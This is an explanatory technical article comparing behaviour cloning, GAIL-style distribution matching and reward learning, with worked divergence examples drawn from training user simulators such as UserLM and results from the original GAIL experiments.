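# Adversarial imitation learning: between cloning human behaviour and learning a reward

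## Learning from human behaviour: the basic ideas

In imitation learning, a machine-learning model learns how to behave from recordings of what someone else did. This helps when people can demonstrate a behaviour, such as driving a car or holding a conversation, more easily than they can write a rule for scoring it. Adversarial imitation learning does this by training two models against each other. One is a classifier, called the discriminator, which learns to distinguish the other model's behaviour from recorded human behaviour. The other model learns to act in ways that the discriminator classifies as human.

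Adversarial imitation learning trains a model to match the whole distribution of human behaviour. It falls between behaviour cloning and reward learning. Behaviour cloning trains a model to predict each recorded human action, one at a time. Reward learning tries to infer what people want, and then trains a model to get more of it. One kind of reward learning uses demonstrations, which are recordings of what people do, and the other uses comparisons, in which people judge which of two behaviours is better.

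### A model that plays the user

A user simulator is a model that plays the human side of a conversation with a chatbot. Assistants that do well on single questions often do worse over several turns, and *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes realistic simulators as a key research focus for both testing and training assistants. The most common way to make a simulator is to prompt an ordinary chatbot to role-play a user. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), the simplest and most widely used version of this needs no human data.

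*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a simulator, UserLM, on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. Removing near-duplicates left 384,336 conversations. For each one, GPT-4o wrote a short summary of what the user wanted, called the intent. UserLM learned to write the user's next message given the intent and the conversation so far, and to produce a special end marker where the real user had left.

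The vocabulary for this comes from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a sequence of decisions. The *state* s is all the information the simulator has, here the intent and the conversation so far. The *action* a is the user's next message, or leaving. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, instead treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as a separate action, so the next state is the old text with one token added. Within a single reply, the only randomness is then in the model's choice of token. Simulating a user is harder because the conversation also depends on the assistant's replies, which the simulator does not control.

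A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s. UserLM is a policy. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions. A demonstration is a trajectory that a person produced. A *reward* r(s,a) scores an action in a state with a number, and the *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward two messages from now counts 0.81 times as much as the same reward now. *Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error. The policy acts and collects rewards, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high returns more probable.

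A chess program can be rewarded for winning, but there is no comparable reward for acting like a realistic user, who might type half a question, get annoyed and leave. Sun and van der Schaar point out that this problem applies to language models in general, because text generation has defined states, actions and transitions but no defined reward. Each of the four positions is a way of dealing with the missing reward.

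### How often a policy visits each situation

Comparing a simulator with real users one message at a time misses something, since a policy also influences which situations it gets into. The occupancy measure captures this. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (the paper that introduced GAIL, the best-known adversarial method), define it as

ρ(s,a) = π(a|s) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s),

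where the sum runs over all time steps t and P(s_t = s) is the probability that the policy is in state s at step t. In words: how often the policy gets to s, discounting later visits, times how often it then does a.

Suppose every conversation opens with an answer that misses the point. The simulated user either rephrases the question, with probability 0.8, which resolves the problem, or complains, with probability 0.2. A complaint always draws an apology, after which the user leaves half the time and tries once more half the time. With γ = 0.9, the pair "opening answer, complain" has an occupancy of 0.2, and the pair "apology, leave" has an occupancy of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09. If the probability of a complaint is wrongly set to 0.6, the error also distorts the later conversation. The occupancy of "apology, leave" triples to 0.27, even though the simulated user behaves the same way after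 an apology.

Ho and Ermon rely on two properties of this quantity. First, each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, and dividing ρ(s,a) by the total for state s gives that policy's probability of taking action a in s (in the example, 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.2). Second, a policy's expected return is Σ ρ(s,a) r(s,a), so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected return under any reward function. A simulator that matched the human occupancy measure would therefore do exactly as well as the humans by their own standards, even if nobody knew what those standards were, as long as they can be expressed as a reward on states and actions.

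If a finished conversation counts as a state that lasts for ever, the entries of ρ add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 in the example. In *Learning from Observation*, Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) multiply ρ by 1−γ so that the entries add up to 1 and ρ becomes an ordinary probability distribution. The comparisons of distributions below assume this scaling.

### Inferring a reward, and training against a classifier

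Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. From recordings of people who rephrase twice and then give up, one might infer a reward for a correct answer and a small penalty for every message typed. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified the main difficulty, which is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. In The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Jordan Alexander (2018) points out the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere, under which all policies are equally good. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) distinguishes harmless ambiguity from ambiguity that affects the best policy. Doubling a reward never changes the best policy, and neither does reward shaping, a particular way of adding terms to the reward. Other differences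 do change it, perhaps only in states that no demonstration contains. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning picks among the candidate rewards by modelling the person as seeking reward plus a bonus for varying their choices. An occasional odd choice then counts as noise and does not rule a reward out.

The generative adversarial network, or GAN, came from work on generating images and similar data. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained a generator, which turns random noise into samples, alongside a discriminator D, which outputs the probability that a sample came from the real data. They compare the pair to counterfeiters and police. Training alternates: some steps to make D more accurate, then a step to make the generator's samples score higher. If p(x) is the probability of a sample x in the real data and q(x) its probability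 under the generator, the most accurate possible discriminator is D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). When the generator matches the data exactly, this equals 1/2 everywhere and the discriminator can do no better than a coin toss. GAIL applies the same scheme to behaviour, with a policy as the generator and state-action pairs as the samples. (Ho and Ermon define D the other way round, as the probability that behaviour came from the model. D from here on means the probability that it is human.)

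### Three ways to measure a mismatch

Write p for the human distribution and q for the model's. Three measures of the distance between them recur throughout this literature:

- Forward KL (for Kullback–Leibler): KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)
- Reverse KL: KL(q‖p) = Σ q log(q/p)
- Jensen–Shannon: KL(p‖m) + KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q)/2

Goodfellow and colleagues use half of that last sum, but the figures here follow Ho and Ermon in using the whole. All three measures are zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. The choice between them matters only when a model cannot copy people perfectly. As *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) notes, restrictions on the policy often make an exact match impossible in practice. The measure then determines which imperfect model counts as better.

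Say the assistant has just offered a code fix that does not work. Half of human users paste the new error message back and half rephrase the request. One in a thousand does something odd and answers as though they were the assistant. (Simulators built from chatbots are at risk of exactly this. Naous and colleagues test for it by having the assistant plead ignorance and counting how often the simulator supplies the answer.) Two imperfect simulators, with natural logarithms throughout:

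| | Humans | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pastes the error | 0.4995 | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| Rephrases | 0.4995 | 0.35 | 0.019 |
| Answers like an assistant | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.001 |
| Forward KL from humans | | 0.35 | 1.30 |
| Reverse KL from humans | | 1.46 | 0.60 |
| Jensen–Shannon from humans | | 0.23 | 0.36 |

Model A is a much better simulator under forward KL but a much worse one under reverse KL. A is also better under Jensen–Shannon divergence, but by a smaller margin than under forward KL.

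The individual terms show why. Forward KL weights each reply by how often *humans* give it. Model A's habit of answering like an assistant has a weight of only 0.001, so its own term adds almost nothing, and the habit raises A's forward KL only by taking probability away from other replies. Model B almost never rephrases, though half of users do, and that single term adds 1.63. Reverse KL weights each reply by how often the *model* gives it. A's assistant-like replies then add 0.30 × log 300, or 1.71, while B's neglect of rephrasing adds nothing. Forward KL is infinite if a model gives zero probability to something humans do, and reverse KL is infinite if a model does something no human ever does. The unhalved Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds 2 log 2, about 1.39.

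For someone testing an assistant, these are quite different failures. With model A, three conversations in ten include a reply that real users almost never give, so the test partly measures how the assistant handles unrealistic behaviour. With model B, every reply is plausible, but users who rephrase make up only one in fifty simulated users instead of half, so an assistant that handles rephrasing badly would still pass.

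Real simulators show a hint of model B's problem. Naous and colleagues sampled 2,000 opening messages each from real users, a prompted GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter version of UserLM, which they trained to give high probability to real users' messages. They then measured how varied the wording was. Real users scored 94.01%, GPT-4o 74.42% and UserLM 94.55%. This fits what we would expect from forward KL, but variety of wording is a crude measure of variety of people, and the two simulators differ in many ways besides the objective.

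Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, give a physical version of the example. Drivers avoid a tree by steering left or right with equal probability, and the model's policy can only be a single bell curve over steering angles. Minimising forward KL spreads the curve over both options and puts its peak in between, so the car hits the tree. Minimising reverse KL puts it on one side. They conclude that reverse KL is the safer choice where copying any one of the human solutions is enough. That is enough for avoiding trees, but not for a simulator meant to represent the whole range of users. A language model is also less prone to this error, because it can give probability to two different replies without giving any to a blend of them. Its errors are more like those of model A, where some probability goes to stray replies.

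Where Jensen–Shannon belongs is a matter of some disagreement. Ke and colleagues group it with forward KL, as a measure that makes a model cover everything humans do. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, group it with reverse KL, as one that favours concentrating on what humans do most. The worked example suggests that both are half right: the ranking agrees with forward KL, and the gap is far smaller. (Burnwal and colleagues go further and write GAIL's objective as reverse KL. Ho and Ermon's own derivation gives Jensen–Shannon, minus a term that rewards randomness in the policy.)

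### What each position needs

Forward KL is an average over human behaviour, so one can reduce it using only recordings, by raising the probability the model gives to what people did. Behaviour cloning does this action by action. Ghasemipour and colleagues write its objective as the forward KL between human and model actions, averaged over the states that humans visited. This leaves out the states the model would reach on its own, so the objective does not measure compounding error, in which small mistakes carry the model somewhere unfamiliar and lead to more mistakes there.

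Reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon both average over the model's own behaviour, so the model has to act during training. A user simulator, for example, has to hold whole conversations with an assistant. Both measures also require the human probability of whatever the model did, which nobody knows. A discriminator trained on human and model samples can estimate the ratio p/q instead, because D/(1−D) equals p/q for the most accurate discriminator. Against model A, that discriminator would give an assistant-like reply a D of about 0.003. Against model B, it would give rephrasing a D of 0.96, since a rephrased request is almost certainly from a human, and a policy trained on that signal would learn to rephrase more.

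Inverse reinforcement learning normally needs the model to act as well, because testing a candidate reward means finding out what behaviour it leads to. AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, 2017) does this with a discriminator built so that one can read a reward out of it. Learning from comparisons replaces demonstrations with people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Sun and van der Schaar note that making these judgements is often easier than producing a good example. Gleave and Toyer add that comparisons can settle ambiguities that demonstrations leave open, but require more mental effort from the people who answer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward to the comparisons and then optimises it. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without fitting a separate reward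 or having the model act.

| Position | Data | What it optimises | Must the model act during training? | What it leaves behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clone the actions (behaviour cloning) | Demonstrations | Probability of each recorded action | No | A policy |
| Match the distribution (GAIL) | Demonstrations | Closeness of the model's occupancy measure to the human one | Yes | A policy |
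| Recover a reward from demonstrations (inverse reinforcement learning, AIRL) | Demonstrations | Fit of a reward to the demonstrated behaviour | Yes, in most methods | A reward, usually with a policy trained on it |
| Learn a reward from comparisons (RLHF) | Judgements of which of two behaviours is better | Agreement with the judgements, then the learned reward | Not to fit the reward; yes to optimise it | A reward and a policy trained on it |

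## The case for cloning: predict each human action

Behaviour cloning turns imitation into ordinary prediction, with the loss

L(π) = − Σ log π(a_t | s_t),

where the sum runs over every step of every demonstration. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that language models learn to predict text with this same loss. A common complaint is that it considers one action at a time, while a conversation or a drive is more than a collection of single actions. That complaint is weaker than it looks.

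### From single actions to whole trajectories

The probability of a trajectory τ is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses:

p_π(τ) = P(s_0) × Π π(a_t | s_t) P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).

The factors P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) are the dynamics. For a user simulator, they describe how the assistant replies. Write π_H for the human policy and p_H for the distribution of human trajectories. If humans and the model face the same environment, then dividing p_H(τ) by p_π(τ) cancels the starting state and all the dynamics, and only the ratio of action probabilities is left. Taking the logarithm and averaging over human trajectories gives

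KL(p_H ‖ p_π) = Σ_t E[ KL(π_H(·|s_t) ‖ π(·|s_t)) ],

where the expectation is over the states humans visit at step t. The right-hand side is the expected cloning loss per demonstration minus a constant, the randomness in human behaviour itself, which no model can change. *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023) lists the trajectory KL as one possible goal for imitation and introduces cloning separately, as supervised learning. Ke and colleagues derive one from the other: the policy that minimises the cloning loss also minimises the forward KL between whole trajectories.

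In the earlier conversation, users who get an unhelpful answer rephrase with probability 0.8 and complain with probability 0.2, and half of those who complain then leave. Suppose a simulator instead complains with probability 0.6 and then leaves with probability 0.9. The error in how often it complains contributes a KL of 0.335. The error in how often it then leaves has a KL of 0.511, but only a fifth of humans complain, so it contributes 0.102. The total is 0.437, and comparing the probabilities of the three possible conversations directly gives the same number.

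Ke and colleagues also prove that the divergence between trajectories is at least as large as the divergence between time-averaged state-action frequencies, because the frequencies discard the order of events. So a cloned policy with a small enough trajectory KL must also take each action in each state about as often as humans do, which is the goal of distribution-matching methods.

The example also shows where those methods differ. The simulator's bad habit of leaving has a weight of 0.2, although the simulator reaches that point in 60% of conversations. Reverse KL between trajectories is the same kind of sum, but weighted by the simulator's own visits, so the habit would have a weight of 0.6.

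With unlimited data and a model that can represent the human policy, the choice between cloning and an adversarial method makes no difference. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, found that the benchmarks in the original GAIL paper are easy in this sense and that cloning does very well on them. When the model is too limited to match people exactly, cloning spreads its probability widely because it minimises forward KL. When demonstrations are scarce, cloning has no information about states outside the recordings, whereas an adversarial method can let the policy act in those states and correct it. Ghasemipour and colleagues built an adversarial method that minimises forward KL, to separate the effect of the divergence from the effect of matching states. They concluded that matching states accounts for most of the adversarial advantage.

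Even a per-step KL of 0.01 adds up to 5 over 500 steps, so the model gives a typical human trajectory about 1/150 of its true probability. The cloning loss does not show which trajectories received the rest of the probability. The chain-rule argument is therefore more reassuring for a five-message chat than for a long drive.

### What makes cloning practical

Cloning trains one model to minimise a single loss, with no opposing model that has to be trained in step with it. By comparison, Ke and colleagues' adversarial methods kept getting stuck on simulated robot tasks until the researchers trained them partly on the true task reward, which imitation learning is supposed to do without.

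Cloning also needs no environment during training. A driving model can learn without a simulator or the risk of crashes, and a simulated user can learn without anyone running an assistant to answer it.

Progress is easy to measure, because anyone can compute the probability that a model gives to demonstrations kept out of training. Ke and colleagues point out that forward KL is the only one of these divergences that one can measure. The others need an estimator, such as a discriminator, which gives only a lower bound. Since the randomness of human behaviour is unknown, held-out likelihood can show which of two models predicts better, but not how far either is from perfect. It is a valid test of prediction, but the driving results below show that better prediction does not guarantee better behaviour.

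Finally, cloning is good at picking up rare behaviour. Suppose 1% of users switch languages mid-conversation and the model does so 0.1% of the time. With cloning, one training example in a hundred directly raises the probability of switching. A perfect discriminator would give the switch a D of 0.91, but a policy that learns by trial and error receives that reward only when it switches, once in a thousand attempts. A policy that never switches would never receive the reward, so it couldn't learn from it.

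### Training on the user's side of the chat

UserLM is a cloned policy that Naous and colleagues trained on the user's side of chat logs, whereas developers normally train on the assistant's side. A conversation with K user messages becomes K+1 training examples, one for each message and one for the decision to end the conversation. Their 343,951 training conversations yielded about 1.05 million examples, and training the 8-billion-parameter UserLM took 227 hours on four graphics processors.

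The main design choice was how detailed to make the intent. Nobody can steer the simulator towards a particular task without an intent, but the simulator just repeats one that is fully detailed. Naous and colleagues therefore used a high-level summary and left the details and wording to the model.

They also found that starting from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, worked better than starting from one already trained as an assistant. When they started from assistants, the 8-billion-parameter model predicted real users worse than the 1-billion-parameter one. They suggest that the synthetic data used to make assistants helpful is very different from what users write.

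They split the data by user, so that nobody's conversations appear in both the training and test sets. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 4 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely tokens. UserLM scored 4.33 on the held-out conversations, compared with 21.40 for an assistant of the same size prompted to play the user.

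*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* directly tests whether predicting users better makes a simulator more useful. The researchers trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user, and had 283 people compare the results. The assistant trained with a simulator cloned from chat logs beat the original assistant 58% of the time. The one trained with a chatbot prompted to role-play a user won 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from a tie. This is good evidence for cloning over prompting, but the study left the comparison between cloning and adversarial training for future work.

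The dynamics cancel only if the simulator is paired with the same assistant that the humans used. The logs in that experiment come from people talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024, so conversations with a newer assistant will reach states that those users never saw.

### When the person knew something the model does not

The cancellation also fails if the person acted on unrecorded information that affects what happens next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a minimal example. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the one with the prize. The recordings show the expert opening each box half the time and always finding a prize, but not what the expert knew.

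A model trained on these recordings learns to open each box with probability 1/2. This prediction is exactly right, so the per-step KL is zero. But when the model acts, it finds the frog half the time. The trajectory "open box 1, find the prize" has probability 1/2 for the expert and 1/4 for the model, so the trajectory KL is log 2, or about 0.69.

The model also wrongly treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is. In the recordings, opening box 1 was proof that the prize was there, so after opening box 1 itself, the model predicts a prize with certainty. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. They also demonstrate it with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If a model with no prior knowledge plays machine 3 and loses, the probability that machine 3 is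 the best should fall from 0.20 to 0.08, but it rises to 0.33 if the model treats its own choice as though the expert had made it. In three runs of twenty rounds, a model that made this mistake settled on the wrong machine twice, while one that didn't use its own choices as evidence found the best machine every time.

Neither more data nor a larger model helps. Ortega and colleagues propose to fix this by asking the expert what they would have done in the situations the model's actions led to, information that recordings cannot provide. They accept that the effect is negligible when the model's observations quickly reveal the missing information.

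User simulators are less vulnerable to this problem. Their hidden information is the user's goals, mood and knowledge, which the assistant cannot see either. The assistant's replies depend only on the visible text, so the dynamics still cancel. A simulator that writes "I'm new to Python" has settled which user it is playing, so it should treat that message as evidence about the user and behave like a beginner from then on. The problem returns if the assistant saw something that the log omits, such as an uploaded file or its memory of earlier chats. It is also more serious for a cloned assistant, whose hidden information often concerns facts about the world. Such an assistant may write that cheeseburgers are on the menu and then take its own sentence as evidence that they are.

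### Learning the wrong cue

Even when no relevant information is hidden from it, a model can predict human actions from the wrong features. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A cloned policy can learn to brake when the light is on. If a stop lasts fifty video frames, this rule is wrong only around the start and end. But when the policy drives the car, it never starts braking, because the light comes on only when the brakes are applied.

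To test this, they added the previous action to the inputs in two control tasks and three Atari games. The policies still predicted held-out actions almost perfectly, but they needed many more demonstrations to perform well, and some never did. In Pong, the extra input improved held-out prediction but lowered the score. They also cite results from a realistic driving game, where a policy that saw the car's past positions had a lower held-out prediction error than one that did not (0.834 against 0.989), but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

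Spencer and colleagues reply that the problem comes from limited data or a limited model rather than from causation. The model can observe everything relevant, so cloning would find the right policy if it had unlimited data covering every situation. In the braking example, the first frame of each stop shows a pedestrian and no light, and enough such frames would teach the model to look at the pedestrian. This seems right in principle, but covering every situation is a demanding condition. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) also describes a case in robot control where copying an input solves the prediction problem exactly, so no amount of data removes the shortcut.

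There are several remedies:

- de Haan and colleagues train policies on different subsets of the inputs, then try them out to see which subset works. This took tens of trial runs.
- *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) targets policies that repeat their previous action, and needs only recordings.
- *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people were looking to guide the model's attention.

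*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* concludes that each form of the problem has so far needed its own fix, unless researchers ask an expert during training, which is expensive.

Switching to another objective does not always solve the problem. GAIL matched the remedy of de Haan and colleagues on one of the control tasks, but only after about 1,500 trial runs, and it did no better than chance on the Atari games. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports the same confusion in rewards learned from human comparisons, even when there are many.

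### Copying mistakes

Cloning makes every recorded action more probable, whether or not it was a good idea. An assistant cloned from human programmers would learn to write bugs about as often as they do. This is a limitation when the aim is to do a task well, and a main reason to learn a reward instead.

A simulator has to reproduce users' mistakes too. Real users leave out details, phrase things confusingly and put in little effort. Naous and colleagues found that assistants prompted to act as users are unrealistically cooperative, even when told to be brief, reveal information gradually and make the occasional typo. An assistant tested only on such simulated users will look better than it is.

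But a cloned simulator also makes mistakes, and forward KL only weakly penalizes those that humans rarely make. Before running UserLM in full conversations, Naous and colleagues had to add simple rules to filter noise from its output. They attribute this noise to the model's small size.

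## The case for matching the whole distribution of behaviour

GAIL corrects a policy's odd behaviour more directly than cloning does. It runs the policy, identifies what the policy does more often than people do, and lowers the reward for that behaviour.

### Acting without learning a reward first

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) from demonstrations. Turning that cost into a policy, which specifies how to act, takes reinforcement learning, and many algorithms are slow because they solve a new reinforcement learning problem each time they adjust the cost. Yet researchers often judged these algorithms by how well the final policy behaved. Ho and Ermon started by asking why an algorithm should learn a cost at all if the aim is to act like the demonstrator.

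To answer this, they worked out which policy the two stages produce together. The first stage looks for a cost function c that solves

maximise over c: −ψ(c) + min_π [ −H(π) + E_π[c(s,a)] ] − E_{π_H}[c(s,a)].

Here E_π is the expected discounted total when policy π acts, π_H is the human policy, and H(π) is the causal entropy, which measures how random the policy's choices are. The formula favours cost functions under which humans do well and even the best other policy does badly. The penalty ψ(c) keeps the cost function from fitting chance patterns in a small dataset. The second stage uses reinforcement learning to find the policy that minimises −H(π) + E_π[c(s,a)] for the chosen cost function.

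Ho and Ermon's Proposition 3.2 says that the resulting policy is the solution of a single problem:

minimise over π: −H(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_H),

where ρ_π and ρ_H are the occupancy measures of the policy and the humans. The function ψ*, the convex conjugate of ψ, is

ψ*(x) = max_c [ Σ x(s,a) c(s,a) − ψ(c) ].

With x = ρ_π − ρ_H, the sum is the amount by which the policy's expected cost exceeds the humans'. So ψ* is the maximum, over all cost functions, of this excess minus the penalty for using that cost function. Inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning therefore matches occupancy measures indirectly, and the choice of ψ determines how the mismatch is measured.

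The proof puts both problems into one function of an occupancy measure and a cost:

L(ρ,c) = −H(ρ) − ψ(c) + Σ (ρ − ρ_H) c.

1. Replace policies by occupancy measures. This loses nothing, because each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. It makes the expected cost linear in ρ, and the set of achievable occupancy measures is convex.
2. Inverse reinforcement learning solves max over c of min over ρ. The matching problem solves min over ρ of max over c. Since L is convex in ρ and concave in c, the order makes no difference, and the two solutions form a saddle point: changing ρ alone cannot lower L, and changing c alone cannot raise it.
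3. The matching solution therefore minimises L at the cost that inverse reinforcement learning found. Reinforcement learning on that cost minimises the same thing. The entropy term makes L strictly convex in ρ, so there is only one minimum, and the two policies are identical.

The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and a search over every possible policy. Neither condition holds in most applications that train a neural network by gradient steps, so the theorem justifies the objective but does not guarantee that training will reach it.

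### Three penalties and the methods they produce

If ψ is constant, the cost function can grow without limit wherever ρ_π and ρ_H differ, so ψ* is infinite unless they are equal. The solution therefore matches the human occupancy measure exactly. This is a problem in practice because ρ_H comes from a finite set of recordings. Most state-action pairs in a large environment never occur in them, and exact matching would prevent the policy from visiting those pairs. For example, a user simulator could send only messages that appear word for word in the logs.

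Another choice sets ψ to zero for costs in a restricted class and to infinity for all others. This gives apprenticeship learning, an older family of methods. In the version by Abbeel and Ng (2004), the costs are weighted sums of hand-chosen features, and the weight vector has length at most 1. The mismatch ψ* is then the distance between the policy's average feature values and the humans'. This scales to large problems, but its success depends on the features. If a simulator's only features were message length and the number of question marks, it could match both averages and still write nonsense.

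For GAIL, Ho and Ermon chose a penalty that averages −c − log(1 − e^c) over the human data and allows any cost function that is negative everywhere. Substituting it into the definition of ψ* cancels the human cost term and leaves

max_c Σ [ ρ_π c + ρ_H log(1 − e^c) ].

Writing e^c as 1 − D turns this into

max_D Σ [ ρ_π log(1 − D) + ρ_H log D ],

which is the usual training objective for a classifier that separates human from model behaviour. The cost function and the discriminator are the same object in two notations, with c = log(1 − D). For the best discriminator, the sum equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence minus 2 log 2, so GAIL's full objective is

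minimise over π: JS(ρ_π, ρ_H) − λH(π),

where λ sets the bonus for randomness. Like the constant penalty, and unlike a short list of features, this measure is zero only when the occupancy measures are equal. But it remains finite when they differ, so a policy can approach a match gradually.

Proposition 3.2 does not require the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Ghasemipour and colleagues extended the construction to a broader family of divergences, in which AIRL is the reverse-KL case. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the choice of ψ* as the central decision and as the point where a designer could use optimal transport, which compares distributions by the effort of moving one onto the other.

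### The training loop

GAIL starts with the demonstrations, an untrained policy and an untrained discriminator, and repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its states and actions.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator, raising log D on human pairs and log(1 − D) on the policy's pairs.
3. Give each of the policy's pairs the reward −log(1 − D), and credit each action with the discounted sum of the rewards from that point on.
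4. Make actions with high totals more probable, changing the policy only slightly.

Ho and Ermon define D the opposite way and have the policy minimise log D, which in the notation used here means maximising −log(1 − D). Ghasemipour and colleagues instead describe GAIL with the reward log D. Both rewards rise as behaviour looks more human, but −log(1 − D) is never negative and log D is never positive, so the choice between them affects whether a policy gains by prolonging an episode.

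For the last step, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies. Estimates of which actions are better are noisy because they come from a limited sample, so a large update could make the policy worse.

GAIL can correct which situations a policy gets into because it credits each action with later rewards. In the earlier conversation, a simulator that complained three times as often as people do also reached "apology, leave" three times as often, with an occupancy of 0.27 against 0.09 for humans. Once it has received the apology, the simulator behaves exactly as people do, so the cloning loss at that point is already as low as it can be. But the best discriminator gives the pair a D of 0.25, so GAIL's reward there is only 0.29, compared with 0.69 for a pair that occurs at the human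 rate. This lower reward reduces the credit given to the complaint that led there.

### One step in numbers

Suppose a simulated user makes a single choice after receiving a code fix that does not work. The policy leaves too often and rephrases too rarely:

| | Humans | Policy | Best D | Reward −log(1 − D) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rephrases | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.714 | 1.25 |
| Pastes the error | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
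| Leaves | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.286 | 0.34 |

The first D is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), and the others are calculated the same way. Rephrasing gets the highest reward, so the policy update makes it more likely.

These rewards are only valid near the current policy. A policy that maximised them would rephrase every time, and its Jensen–Shannon divergence from humans would rise from 0.13 to 0.43. A smaller step, to probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, would lower the divergence to 0.06. The discriminator then needs retraining. With the new policy, the best D for rephrasing is 0.625, and the gap between the highest and lowest rewards shrinks from 0.92 to 0.58.

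When the policy matches the humans exactly, D is 0.5 for all three replies and each earns a reward of 0.69. Because the rewards are equal, they provide no training signal to favour one reply over another. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls the discriminator uninformative at a perfect match.

This is why GAIL keeps the policy and discards the discriminator. The low reward for leaving means that *this* policy leaves too often, not that users dislike leaving. If the policy left only 10% of the time, leaving would have a D of 0.667 and earn a reward of 1.10. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) draws the same distinction between GAIL's moving target and a fixed, reusable reward. Its method, for a different kind of generative model, trains a discriminator once against the starting model and then freezes it.

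### The original experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, ranging from balancing a pole on a cart to controlling a humanoid body with 17 action dimensions. They compared it with cloning and two forms of apprenticeship learning. The demonstrations came from policies trained with TRPO on each task's true cost, not from people, and each contained about 50 state-action pairs. The researchers could also use the true cost to score the imitators exactly.

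Some of the average scores, where higher is better:

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | Expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

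On the larger tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance. On Humanoid it matched the expert with every amount of data, while cloning stayed below 60%. Both apprenticeship methods scored between about 5,100 and 5,400 on Humanoid whether they had 80 demonstrations or 240. This is what one would expect if their restricted cost functions limited performance regardless of the amount of data. On Ant, both methods did worse than choosing actions at random.

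On Reacher, by contrast, cloning beat GAIL and came close to the expert. With four demonstrations, GAIL scored worse than random actions, which averaged −43.2. A small entropy bonus raised GAIL's score to −32.4, still far below cloning's.

GAIL also needed a lot of interaction with the environment. For HalfCheetah it ran 500 iterations of 50,000 state-action pairs each, or 25 million pairs, to imitate as few as 200 recorded ones. Ho and Ermon say TRPO needed a comparable amount to train the experts from the true cost function. In a physics simulator, it is reasonable to accept this much interaction in exchange for needing few demonstrations. The trade is less attractive for a user simulator, where every step requires a reply from an assistant. Ho and Ermon suggested starting from a cloned policy to save time.

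Spencer and colleagues later found that these benchmarks are easy for cloning, so the scores are better evidence that GAIL can work than that cloning must fail.

### Between cloning and reward learning

Matching the distribution is an objective between cloning and reward learning, in the sense that GAIL uses the methods of reward learning but shares cloning's goal of doing what people do. A policy that outperformed the demonstrators would have a different occupancy measure, so the discriminator would lower its reward.

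AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano points out in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that Abbeel and Ng's method can never do better than the expert, even though it uses a reward function throughout. The method also reproduces every quirk of the expert's behaviour that its features can measure.

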